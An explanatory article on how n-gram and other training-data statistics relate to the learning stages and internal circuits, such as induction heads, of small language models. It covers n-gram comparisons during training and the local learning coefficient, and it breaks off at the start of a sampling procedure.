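# How training-data statistics shape the learning stages and internal algorithms of small language models

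## Small language models and the regularities in their training text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. During training, it processes a large body of text, and an optimiser adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to give higher probability to the pieces that actually came next. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around a mechanism that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.

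Small transformers pass through recognisable stages as they train. By the end, some of their parts store particular word patterns from the training text, while others run simple procedures that work on any text. A line of research that took shape around 2021 tries to explain both the stages and what these parts do by the statistics of the training text, such as which words follow which, how often phrases recur and how brackets nest.

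### Prediction and loss

The pieces of text are tokens, usually words or fragments of words, and they come from a fixed vocabulary. At every position the model gives a probability to each token in that vocabulary. If the token that really follows had probability p, the loss at that position is −ln p. Averaging over all positions gives the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

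The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. Giving the correct next token a probability of one half results in a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in a hundred results in 4.6. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens, as an untrained model roughly does, has a loss of about 8.5.

The loss never reaches zero, because text is not fully predictable. It is the sum of the text's own unpredictability (its entropy) and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Training can reduce only the divergence. The formula has no term for grammar or meaning, so structure in the text affects the weights only by making some token easier to predict.

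### The regularities

The patterns below recur throughout this research.

| Regularity | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A single token and its overall frequency | "the" is 2 of the 6 words in "the cat sat on the mat" |
| Bigram | Two consecutive tokens | "Barack Obama" |
| Longer n-gram | A run of n consecutive tokens | "Chamber of Commerce", with n = 3 |
| Skip n-gram | An n-gram whose tokens may have other tokens between them | "keep … in mind" |
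| Multigram | A common token sequence, contiguous or gapped, usually three or four tokens long | "Chamber of Commerce" and "keep … in mind" both count |
| Induction pattern | A sequence that repeats within one context | "Mr Quill … Mr", then "Quill" |
| Dyck pattern | Correctly nested brackets | "( [ ] )", but not "( [ ) ]" |
| Context-free grammar | Rules that rewrite a symbol as a string, which may contain the same symbol again | S becomes "( S ) S" or nothing, which yields every correct nesting of parentheses |
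| Markov chain of order k | A random sequence in which the next symbol depends only on the last k | With k = 1: after A, B follows nine times in ten |
| Zipfian frequency | A few items are very common and most are rare, with frequency falling roughly as one over rank | 6%, 3%, 2%, 1.5% … |

These categories overlap. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) treats Dyck patterns as a special case of skip n-grams, and it counts quotation marks, "neither … nor" and "Why … ?" as brackets. An n-gram model, which predicts each token from counts of what followed the previous n−1 tokens, is a Markov chain of order n−1.

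More importantly, the patterns differ in how well a table of counts can capture them. A table could list every common bigram or multigram in a corpus with its frequency. It could not list an induction pattern this way, because the pattern's tokens can be anything, including a surname that never appeared in the corpus. The evidence for "Quill" is a few lines earlier in the same document. Brackets are an intermediate case. No finite table covers every depth of nesting, but ordinary prose rarely nests deeply, so a table of common cases would cover much of it.

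### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns tokens into predictions in a few steps. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these steps in a way that makes the parts easy to separate.

1. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers.
2. That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each position. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its result back in.
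3. Attention heads, arranged in layers, carry information between positions. At each position a head computes a query, and at that position and every earlier one it computes a key and a value. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head then adds the weighted average of the values, after a further linear map, to the stream at the current position.
4. An output map, the unembedding, turns the final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

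Standard transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately. Much of the work on very small models uses "attention-only" models, which leave these layers out. Elhage and colleagues estimate that MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they describe their limited understanding of those layers as a major weakness of their work.

An attention head's query and key weights determine which position it reads from, and a separate set of weights, the value and output weights, determines how the information there affects the prediction. Most of what follows depends on this separation.

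### What each added layer makes possible

A model with no attention layers has only the embedding and the output map. It cannot move information between positions, so its prediction depends only on the current token, and at best it reproduces the bigram statistics of its corpus. Every larger transformer also has this direct path from embedding to output, which tends to supply the bigrams that more general rules miss, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

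One attention layer adds skip-trigrams of the form "A … B C", where B is the current token and C is the prediction. Elhage and colleagues showed this by multiplying out the model's matrices. The result is a sum of the direct path and one term per head, and each head's term depends on two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. One table gives the weight on an earlier token A when the current token is B. The other gives how much attending to A changes the score of each possible next token C. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, but a researcher can search for the largest ones to see what the head has stored.

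Each table links only two of the three tokens, which produces a characteristic error. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its attention table must link "in" and "at" to "keep", and its output table must link "keep" to "mind" and "bay". The head then also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors. Presumably, raising the probability of the correct phrases improves the model's predictions more than raising that of the wrong ones worsens them.

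Attention heads in one-layer models also copy tokens. In a model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads, by one measure, mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. This copying still depends on corpus statistics, since a head attends back only to tokens that could plausibly follow the current one.

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. Elhage and colleagues call this composition, and in the small two-layer models they studied, it served mainly to form the induction circuit.

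### The induction circuit, step by step

Given the text "the cat sat on the mat and the cat", with one token per word, the model must predict the tenth token.

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends, at every position, to the position just before, and writes a copy of that token's information into the stream. The third position now holds two facts: the token here is "sat", and the token before it was "cat".
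2. An induction head in the second layer forms its query at the last position from the current token, "cat". It forms its keys from the information that the previous-token head wrote. The query therefore matches positions whose preceding token was "cat", and the only such position is the third.
3. The induction head reads the token at that position, "sat", and raises its score as the next token.

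In step 2, the keys are shifted by one position so that each describes the previous token. The head at the second "cat" therefore attends to the token after the first "cat", which is the continuation. Without the shift, it would attend to the first "cat" itself, which doesn't help predict what follows. If "sat" does come next, the same steps then promote "on", and the circuit can reproduce a whole passage this way. When the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied find no match, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and have little effect.

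One step earlier in the example, the current token is the third "the". The words "cat" and "mat" each follow an earlier "the", so the head splits its attention between them and raises the probability of both. An idealised induction head thus computes bigram frequencies over the current context, meaning the share of the current token's earlier occurrences that were followed by each candidate.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) generalises this to matches on the last k tokens. Its estimate for a candidate s is the fraction of earlier occurrences of those k tokens that were followed by s. (The paper calls this a "conditional k-gram", though it counts runs of k + 1 tokens.) In one of its constructions, a first-layer head combines the last k tokens into a single vector, weighting successive positions by powers of three to preserve their order. Another first-layer head does the same for the k tokens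 before each position, and a second-layer head compares the two vectors. The paper also proves that two layers with one head each are enough for any k.

That statement is about the existence of such weights, which training may or may not reach. The paper proves a result about training only for k = 1, in a simplified model.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a one-layer model can solve this task only if its size grows at least in proportion to the length n of the text. They measure size as the number of heads times the width of the vectors times the bits of numerical precision. Two layers need only a constant number of heads, constant width, and precision that grows as log n. In the proof, the text stores k bits, with a marker in front of one of them, and the model must output the marked bit. The stored bits contribute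 the same amount to a single layer's weighted average wherever the marker is, so that contribution has to encode all k of them at once. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports a similar limit for Dyck languages, which no single-layer transformer of fixed size can recognise at every length.

These theorems describe what happens as texts get long, so they establish less about actual small models than their titles suggest. For a model with eight heads, a width of 256 and 16-bit numbers, the product of the three is about 33,000. That is far more than a context of 1,024 tokens, so the bound does not rule out a one-layer solution at that scale. The evidence against one comes from experiments. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on the task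 but two-layer models were not.

### Memorised patterns and general procedures

Elhage and colleagues compare one-layer models to look-up tables of skip-trigrams, and two-layer models to a program running an algorithm. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. This rule applies to any A and B, so the head does not memorise a fixed table of n-gram statistics.

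Memorisation here means storing particular patterns from the training data in the weights. A general procedure also works on patterns that the data never contained, so the two can be distinguished by testing a model on such patterns. Elhage and colleagues fed their two-layer model a string of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. Corpus statistics don't help predict such a string, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions. Olsson and colleagues used this test to define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raises that token's score.

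A related distinction concerns the source of an answer. In-weights learning means answering from what the model stored during training, and in-context learning means answering from information in the current input. The two distinctions usually match, but not always. For example, the copying heads of a one-layer model take the token from the context but use stored statistics to decide where copying makes sense.

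One question is whether the order in which a model learns things follows the statistics of its data. The two-layer model that Wang and colleagues studied learned bigrams first, then multigrams, and then formed the two parts of the induction circuit one after the other. This order may reflect a progression from simple statistics to complex ones, but the later patterns also require more of the model's components, so the architecture alone might produce it. Distinguishing these explanations requires experiments that change the data while holding the model fixed.

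The other question is which regularities a model memorises and which it handles by a general procedure. A model that closes brackets correctly might be tracking the nesting, or it might have memorised many common bracketed phrases. Its output on ordinary text could look much the same either way.

### Why researchers use small models

Small models take little compute to retrain, so researchers can repeat training runs, and a single run can be misleading. Wang and colleagues trained their model from four different random starting points, and two runs developed two induction heads while the other two developed only one. Retraining also lets researchers make controlled changes to the data. To do this, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained each of their models from scratch on one billion tokens, saving 30 checkpoints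 (copies of the weights at points during training) per model.

The data is also small enough to count in full. Wang and colleagues cut their vocabulary to 5,000 tokens, so there are 25 million possible bigrams, and a table of their counts fits easily in a computer's memory. They trained for about 50,000 steps on 100 texts per step, with 1,024 tokens in each text, for a total of about five billion tokens.

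The models range from one-layer toy models to models of about 160 million parameters, and include this two-layer model with eight heads per layer and about 3 million parameters. Aoyama and colleagues worked mostly with a two-layer model of 50 million parameters, trained others of 125 and 350 million, and checked their results on models of up to 7 billion from Pythia, a public family with checkpoints from unusually early in training. Parameter counts can be misleading for the smallest models. In the 3-million-parameter model, the embedding table and the output map take up about 2.6 million parameters, so the sixteen attention heads have only a few hundred thousand weights in total.

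## Comparing a model's predictions with n-gram counts during training

Researchers can directly test whether a language model learns low-order statistics before high-order ones by building n-gram models from its training data. At each checkpoint, they measure how close the language model's predictions are to those of a unigram model, a bigram model and so on. Several groups have found that the closest match moves to longer n-grams as training goes on, which is the main evidence that models learn in this order. The pattern is well established, but it is less clear how much of it comes from stored n-grams, because the predictions can agree for other reasons.

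### The procedure

1. Fix the tokeniser, so that the counts and the predictions refer to the same units. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models with different tokenisers, so they counted whole words and tested only words that are a single token in every model's vocabulary.
2. Count n-grams in the text that the model trained on, by sliding a window of n tokens along the corpus. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, cut his corpus into pieces of 2,048 tokens for training and counted only within pieces, because the model never sees a sequence that crosses a cut. For larger corpora, Michaelov and colleagues used infini-gram, an index that returns the count of any sequence. Ready-made counts also exist: *The COUNT* (2026) comes with a set for the whole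 of Dolma 3, a pretraining corpus.
3. Choose a rule for sequences that never occur in the corpus, since a raw count would give them a probability of zero. Backoff drops the earliest token of the context until a count exists. A simple version called Stupid Backoff multiplies the result by 0.4 for each token dropped. Katz backoff takes a little probability from the sequences that did occur and shares it among those that did not, so the total stays at one. Adjusting observed counts in this way is a form of smoothing.
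4. Run each checkpoint on text from outside the training data and compare. The KL divergence compares two full distributions over the vocabulary. A correlation compares only the log-probabilities that the two models give to the word that actually came next.
5. Plot the result against training steps for each n, and note where agreement is greatest.

### A worked example

Take a corpus of 20 tokens, counting each full stop as one:

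*the cat sat on the mat . the dog sat on the cat . the cat saw the dog .*

| Token | Count | Unigram probability | Next token, with its bigram probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6 | 0.30 | cat 1/2, dog 1/3, mat 1/6 |
| cat | 3 | 0.15 | sat 1/3, saw 1/3, full stop 1/3 |
| full stop | 3 | 0.15 | the 1 |
| dog | 2 | 0.10 | sat 1/2, full stop 1/2 |
| sat | 2 | 0.10 | on 1 |
| on | 2 | 0.10 | the 1 |
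| mat | 1 | 0.05 | full stop 1 |
| saw | 1 | 0.05 | the 1 |

Suppose that, after "the", some checkpoint gives "cat" a probability of 0.40, "dog" 0.30, "mat" 0.10, and each of the other five tokens 0.04. Its KL divergence from the bigram model, for this one context, is:

KL(bigram ‖ model) = 1/2 · ln(0.50/0.40) + 1/3 · ln(0.333/0.30) + 1/6 · ln(0.167/0.10) ≈ 0.23 nats

The same calculation with the unigram model gives 0.71 nats. An earlier checkpoint that reproduced word frequencies would be 0 nats from the unigram model and 1.20 nats from the bigram model. So between the two checkpoints, the model moved away from unigram predictions and towards bigram ones. A real study averages these values over thousands of contexts.

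Swapping the two distributions makes the KL divergence infinite, because the checkpoint gives "sat" a probability of 0.04 and the bigram table gives it zero. Nguyen avoided this problem by using the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. It always lies between 0 and 1, and in this example it is 0.20.

Backoff also fills in the zeros. "On" never follows "cat" in this corpus, so Stupid Backoff gives it a score of 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. All the scores after "cat" then add up to 1.28, so they are not true probabilities and would need rescaling before a KL calculation. Michaelov and colleagues used the scores in a correlation, which doesn't require them to add up to one.

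### The first evidence of a climb

The idea that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones came from work on images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) found in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that image classifiers at first rely on low-order statistics of their inputs, such as the mean and covariance, and use higher-order ones only later.

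*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) extended this idea to text. If each token is represented as a vector with a 1 at its own place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else, the moments of a token sequence (its means, covariances and higher-order equivalents) are n-gram probabilities. These include skip n-gram probabilities, such as the probability that the first token is "pear" and the third is "apple", which is a second-order moment.

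They also gave a reason to expect low orders first. Expanding the average loss L around the mean input μ gives a sum in which each term multiplies one moment of the data by one derivative of the loss:

E[L(x)] = Σ (∂^α L)(μ) / α! · E[(x − μ)^α]

Here α records which components of the input enter the moment and how often. The factorial in the denominator grows quickly with the order, so the higher-order terms should contribute very little at the start of training. An optimiser would then gain most by fitting the low-order terms first. This argument assumes that the derivatives behave reasonably at initialisation. Belrose and colleagues offer it as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof.

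The experiments measured the loss of Pythia models on text generated from n-gram models. Text from a bigram model has the bigram frequencies of the original corpus and no further structure. A checkpoint that relies only on bigrams should do well on this text, while one that relies on longer patterns should do worse, because those patterns are missing.

For models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the loss on unigram and bigram text fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The loss on unigram text reached its low point first. The random seed made very little difference, and a longer learning-rate warm-up did not consistently change the shape of the curves. On trigram text, the loss levelled off for a while instead of rising.

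The first fall in loss and the rise that follows fit a model that learns short n-grams and then moves beyond them. The second fall seems to have a different cause. Belrose and colleagues plotted the 12-billion-parameter model's loss by position in the text. At early checkpoints the loss was uniform across positions, but after step 8,000 it decreased along each bigram sequence. This suggests that the model was estimating bigram frequencies from the earlier tokens in the sequence, as an idealised induction head does. A low loss on bigram text late in training is therefore weak evidence that the weights still store a bigram table.

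In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2024), Chang, Tu and Bergen made the comparison on ordinary text. They trained five models of 124 million parameters from different random seeds, saved 222 checkpoints of each, and recorded the loss on a million tokens from outside the training data. The correlation between the models' losses and those of a unigram model peaked at around step 1,000. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models peaked later, in that order.

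The early stages are also visible in the text these models generated. At step 100, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop. At step 1,000, 86.5% of their completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000 they generally wrote coherent sentences. The sampling settings favoured the most probable tokens, so these figures exaggerate how narrow the underlying predictions were.

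The five runs resembled each other most when they matched the unigram model. Their similarity then fell slowly to a low point near the 5-gram peak and rose for the rest of training. The runs apparently learn the same word frequencies but vary a little in how they first go beyond bigrams.

Chang and colleagues then looked at individual tokens in context. For each one, they defined the age of acquisition as the step at which its loss first falls halfway from chance level to its minimum. Frequent tokens had earlier ages of acquisition and lower final losses. They measured forgetting as the sum of all later increases in a token's loss. Token frequency accounted for about 8% of the variance in forgetting, and 5-gram probability added another 15 percentage points. Predictions of likely n-grams tend to stay stable once learned, while predictions of unlikely ones keep changing. They therefore describe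 training as early n-gram learning followed by gradual refinement of the rarer cases.

After accounting for frequency, they found, surprisingly, that tokens with a higher 5-gram probability had slightly later ages of acquisition. The likely explanation is that many improbable tokens get an early age of acquisition even though the model never learns to predict them. The loss on these tokens is lowest during the unigram stage, when any common word gets some probability, and then rises. Among 122 extreme cases, with very low 5-gram probability and very early acquisition, 96% never improved on chance by more than 5%.

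### The same phases in three architectures

These language experiments all used transformers, so the architecture might still account for the order of learning. Michaelov and colleagues tested this by training different architectures on the same data.

The team trained 18 models, using six random seeds for each of three architectures: Pythia (a transformer), Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a recurrent network). Mamba and RWKV carry forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads to access earlier positions. The models had between 130 and 169 million parameters and used the same tokeniser. For a given seed, all three architectures processed the same text in the same order, about two billion tokens in all. The team released 73 checkpoints per model and analysed ten of them.

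The comparison also included existing Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with ten seeds for each of the smaller sizes, and GPT-2 models with 117 and 345 million parameters. The analysis covered 1,418 checkpoints in total.

The test items were single words in natural sentences from the web. The team discarded sentences that appeared in either training corpus and picked one word per sentence, in the fifth position or later. Of about 158,000 words, they used 77,999 for the main analysis and 39,474 to check it.

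In the first experiment, they correlated each checkpoint's log-probabilities with those of 1- to 5-gram models. In all three architectures, the correlation peaked first for 1-grams, then for 2-grams, and so on up to 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models. From step 80 onwards, any two of the 18 new models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with each other at the same step, whatever their architecture.

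The second experiment asked how much of a model's behaviour three simple quantities can explain together. These were the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its semantic similarity to the context, for which the team took public word vectors and compared the word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. They fitted a linear regression at every checkpoint and found three phases:

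| Phase | Weight on frequency | Weight on 5-gram probability | Weight on similarity | Variance explained by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rises sharply to its peak | Slightly below zero | Rises | Reaches 86–98%, depending on the model |
| 2 | Falls | Rises sharply | Dips a little early on, with one set of word vectors | Falls sharply |
| 3 | Settles | Settles | Remains positive | Levels off in smaller models, and stays above 50% in all |

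The three quantities overlap, so Michaelov and colleagues report only the share of variance that all three explain together. The regression weights show which quantity matters more at a given time, but not how much of the 98% each one explains.

That figure describes the end of phase 1, when the models do little more than reproduce word frequencies. The fit is worse for fully trained models, and it drops most in the largest ones, which by then are starting to outperform the smaller models on standard benchmarks. In fully trained models, frequency, 5-grams and similarity still explain at least half of the variance.

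Small models continue to rely more on word frequency and less on 5-grams than larger models do, perhaps because they have less capacity for longer patterns. But even the larger models still give frequent words more probability than the 5-gram counts justify.

The timing of the phases varies more than their order. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes reached them later. The amount of text processed doesn't explain the timing either. The models trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, although each step covered a quarter as many tokens.

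Models without attention heads go through the same phases, so attention can't be the cause of their order. The remaining possible causes are the statistics of text, the task of predicting the next token, and the gradient-based training that all these models share. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task may be decisive, so that any next-word predictor has to go through an n-gram phase first. Their experiments don't separate the task's effect from those of the other two, and their Mamba and RWKV models were small and trained only briefly.

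### How many predictions match a simple rule

Correlations describe a model's average behaviour, but Nguyen examined individual predictions, measuring how often the model's top choice matched that of at least one n-gram rule. He trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a 480-million-token corpus of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter transformer on Wikipedia.

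His rules are more general than ordinary n-grams. Each rule takes up to seven tokens of context and either keeps each token, drops it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. It then predicts the next token from counts of the tokens that followed the resulting pattern in the training data. In one story, after "Roxy loved to", the best-fitting rule used the pattern "full stop, any token, loved to". Both the rule and the model predicted "play", though the next word in the story was "climb".

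For every position, Nguyen picked the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's, and checked whether the two had the same top choice. For TinyStories, the agreement in per cent was:

| Rules allowed | 1 token of context | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 7 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed backoff rule | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Best unbroken n-gram | 30.0 | 52.2 | 61.5 | 65.6 |
| Best n-gram with dropped tokens | 30.0 | 53.1 | 64.8 | 71.1 |
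| Best of all, with wildcards | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

With a slightly different distance measure, the highest figure is 79% for TinyStories and 68% for Wikipedia. The fixed backoff rule reaches only 44% on Wikipedia.

The higher numbers depend on choosing one of several hundred rules after seeing the model's answer. The first two rows of the table use the same unbroken contexts, so the nine-point difference at seven tokens comes entirely from this hindsight. A set with one rule per vocabulary token, each predicting that token with certainty, would always agree with the model and explain nothing. Nguyen guards against this by also reporting the average variational distance, which such rules could not make small. For the full set, it falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the match extends beyond the model's top choice. He calls the results descriptive, not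 explanatory, because they don't make it possible to predict which rule will fit. The 44–57% range is a fairer estimate of how well a rule chosen in advance reproduces a finished model.

His results during training match the other studies. Distances to rules with up to four tokens of context fell early and later rose, while distances to rules with six and seven tokens were still falling at the end. He also found that the best-fitting rule became better at predicting the true next token as training went on, so part of what the model learns is which pieces of the context to use. With one pass through TinyStories, increasing model size from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised accuracy from 63% to 67%, while agreement with the rules stayed at about 78%.

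### Agreement without a stored table

A model can match a bigram table without storing word pairs. In the toy corpus, the nouns "cat", "dog" and "mat" occur three times, twice and once, and their probabilities after "the" are in the same proportions, at 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A model that predicts a noun after "the", with each noun's probability in proportion to its overall frequency, would therefore reproduce this row of the table. Experiments on artificial grammars can test whether models learn categories such as nouns before they learn specific word pairs.

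*Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that transformers do worse than count-based methods when the next-symbol probabilities are arbitrary. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can represent any n-gram model, so the difficulty is in learning one. Natural word pairs are far from arbitrary, which may be why a model's predictions come to match their counts so easily.

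Some tests narrow down the possibilities:

- Give the model a single token with no other context, and compare its prediction with the bigram row for that token. Nguyen did this for all 22,800 distinct tokens in TinyStories, and trained a second model that could only ever see one token. The second model was much closer to the bigram table. The difference between the two measures how far ordinary training, where a token almost always has more context, weakens the learning of bigrams.
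- Test pairs for which a table and a category rule disagree, such as a noun that is common overall but rare after a particular verb.
- Look inside the model. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) identifies a single direction in the models' internal vectors that encodes the unigram distribution. In Pythia it is absent at initialisation and present within a few thousand steps. This shows that the model represents word frequencies, which behavioural agreement alone would not.

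Part of the climb might also come simply from the model getting better at predicting text. On a large enough corpus, a 5-gram model approximates real text better than a bigram model does, so any model that improves will tend to move closer to the 5-gram model, whatever it has learned. The best evidence against this explanation is shared mistakes, since a model that draws on short n-grams should be wrong where they are wrong. Examples are the excess probability that trained models give to frequent words and the low loss of early checkpoints on text generated from bigrams.

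The agreement is also hard to trace to a particular training set. Michaelov and colleagues repeated their regressions with counts from the wrong corpus, using the Pile (Pythia's training data) for models trained on OpenWebText, and OpenWebText for Pythia. The results barely changed. This shows that the results are robust, as they say, but also that the match could reflect English in general. Linking a model's behaviour to its own data requires retraining on data with different statistics.

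### Overlapping orders and sparse counts

Unigram, bigram and 5-gram probabilities are correlated because a common word tends to be likely in most contexts. In Chang and colleagues' data, the correlation between a token's frequency and its 5-gram log-probability was 0.63. The predictions of a model that had learned only word frequencies would therefore also correlate with 5-gram probabilities. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues predicted the 5-gram score from frequency and kept only the remainder. Michaelov and colleagues' joint regression has a similar effect, which is why the weight on 5-grams in phase 1 is slightly negative even as the raw correlation with them rises.

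An exact decomposition is available as well. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits the bigram log-probability into two parts:

ln p(next | current) = ln p(next) + PMI(next; current)

The second part, pointwise mutual information (PMI), measures how much the current token raises or lowers the probability of the next one. In the toy corpus, the log-probability of "cat" after "the" is ln 0.5 = −0.69, which is the sum of the unigram log-probability of "cat", ln 0.15 = −1.90, and a PMI of 1.20. Comparing a model with the PMI shows whether it has learned anything about the pair beyond the frequency of "cat". The trigram version adds a term for the information from one token further back.

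*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses unigram, bigram and trigram counts together to predict when Pythia models acquire a fact, based on how strongly each count favours the right answer to a factual question. For the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, the weight shifted from unigrams to longer n-grams during training, and at the end trigrams had 2.7 to 4.9 times the weight of unigrams. Because the counts exist before training starts, predicting from them is a stricter test than choosing the best rule afterwards.

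Long n-grams also suffer from sparse data. If a context occurred only once in the corpus, a raw count gives its one recorded continuation a probability of 1. A language model would rarely be that certain, so it will seem to disagree with long n-grams even if it uses them. In Nguyen's Wikipedia results, for example, using more than four tokens of context with his fixed backoff rule did not bring the predictions closer to the model's. The average variational distance was smallest with four tokens, at 0.597, and was 0.600 with seven.

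Backoff reduces this problem but makes the overlap worse. When a 5-gram is missing from the corpus, its score comes from a shorter n-gram, possibly with a discount, so much of a "5-gram" curve can reflect trigram and bigram scores. A careful study would report how often backoff occurred at each order and repeat the comparison on contexts with enough occurrences. Nguyen's wildcards are another remedy, since they pool the counts of similar contexts.

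He also found that a context's count only partly predicts how well n-gram rules fit a model's predictions. He trained five models on the same data in different orders and compared their predictions for about six thousand seven-token contexts. Some n-gram rule usually fitted the predictions well where the models agreed, even for rare contexts, but no single rule could fit all five models where they disagreed. Repeated runs therefore help to distinguish a poor fit caused by too little data from one caused by noise in training.

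### Checkpoints that are too far apart

The order of two peaks is uncertain when the checkpoints around them are far apart. The loss on unigram and bigram text reaches its lowest point between steps 64 and 256, but Pythia's early public checkpoints are at powers of two, so the only one between those steps is at step 128. If the two low points were 30 steps apart, they could easily appear at the same checkpoint. Michaelov and colleagues analysed ten checkpoints for each of their own models, also spaced roughly a factor of two apart. They released 73, so a finer analysis would need no new training.

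For this reason, Chang and colleagues steadily increased the gap between checkpoints from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run, or about 100 + 0.025t at step t. Neighbouring checkpoints were therefore about 125 steps apart around the unigram peak at step 1,000.

Dense checkpoints can be hard to interpret because the loss on a single token can jump up or down while the average over all tokens falls smoothly. Comparing training runs shows which jumps are real. Chang and colleagues found that, for a typical token in its context, the learning curve from one run was closer to the same token's curve from a second run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The two runs' curves often had the same peaks and dips.

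## Dating the stages of training from the shape of the loss

Comparing a model with n-gram counts can reveal only the patterns that a researcher chose to count. The loss curve doesn't depend on that choice, but stages are hard to see in it. The loss is an average over every token in the test text, so a new ability that helps with only a few tokens barely changes the curve's slope. In the small language model described below, the loss fell by about 4.5 nats during training, and only 0.18 nats of that came in the stage when the induction circuit started to form.

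A flat loss curve can also be misleading. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied transformers on algorithmic tasks, where the loss often stays level for a long time and then drops suddenly. They found that the model often develops a partial solution during this plateau.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) looks for stages in a different quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a trained solution. Researchers can estimate the LLC without knowing what the model is learning.

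### The volume of nearly equivalent weights

Let w* be a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, where no small change to the weights lowers it. Now allow the loss to exceed its minimum by a small tolerance c. The weights near w* that stay within this tolerance fill some volume V(c), which shrinks as c gets smaller. The LLC, written λ, is the exponent that describes how fast it shrinks:

V(c) ∝ c^λ as c approaches 0

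(In some cases the formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

With a single weight, the volume is the length of an interval. If the loss is w², it is at most c when w is between −c^(1/2) and c^(1/2), so the length is 2c^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2c^(1/4) and λ = 1/4.

| Loss | Length at c = 0.01 | Length at c = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.20 | 0.020 | 10 | 1/2 |
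| 100w² | 0.02 | 0.002 | 10 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Unchanged | Unchanged | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the valley of 100w² is ten times narrower than that of w² but shrinks at the same rate, so the LLC does not measure curvature.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, the terms' contributions to the LLC add up. For w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, the LLC is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. A model with d weights that all behave like w² has an LLC of d/2. The LLC is therefore a little like half the number of weights in effective use, which is why researchers read it as a measure of complexity. Solutions with a low LLC are called degenerate, meaning many changes to the weights have little or no effect on the loss.

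Measures based on second derivatives miss some of these differences. At the origin, the second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are all zero, but the LLC is 1/2 for the first function and 1/4 for the second.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can compute this volume directly for millions of weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced an estimator that samples weights near w* instead. The samples come from the distribution

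p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ ℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where ℓ is the loss, nβ sets how strongly the distribution favours low loss, and γ sets how strongly it favours weights close to w*. The estimate is the average increase in loss over these samples, multiplied by nβ:

λ̂ = nβ (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*))

The one-weight case shows why this works. With a loss of w² and γ = 0, the distribution is a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ), which is also the average loss. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for a loss of w⁴ gives 1/4.

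To draw the samples, Lau and colleagues used stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise and, here, a pull back towards the starting point. For one checkpoint, the procedure is:

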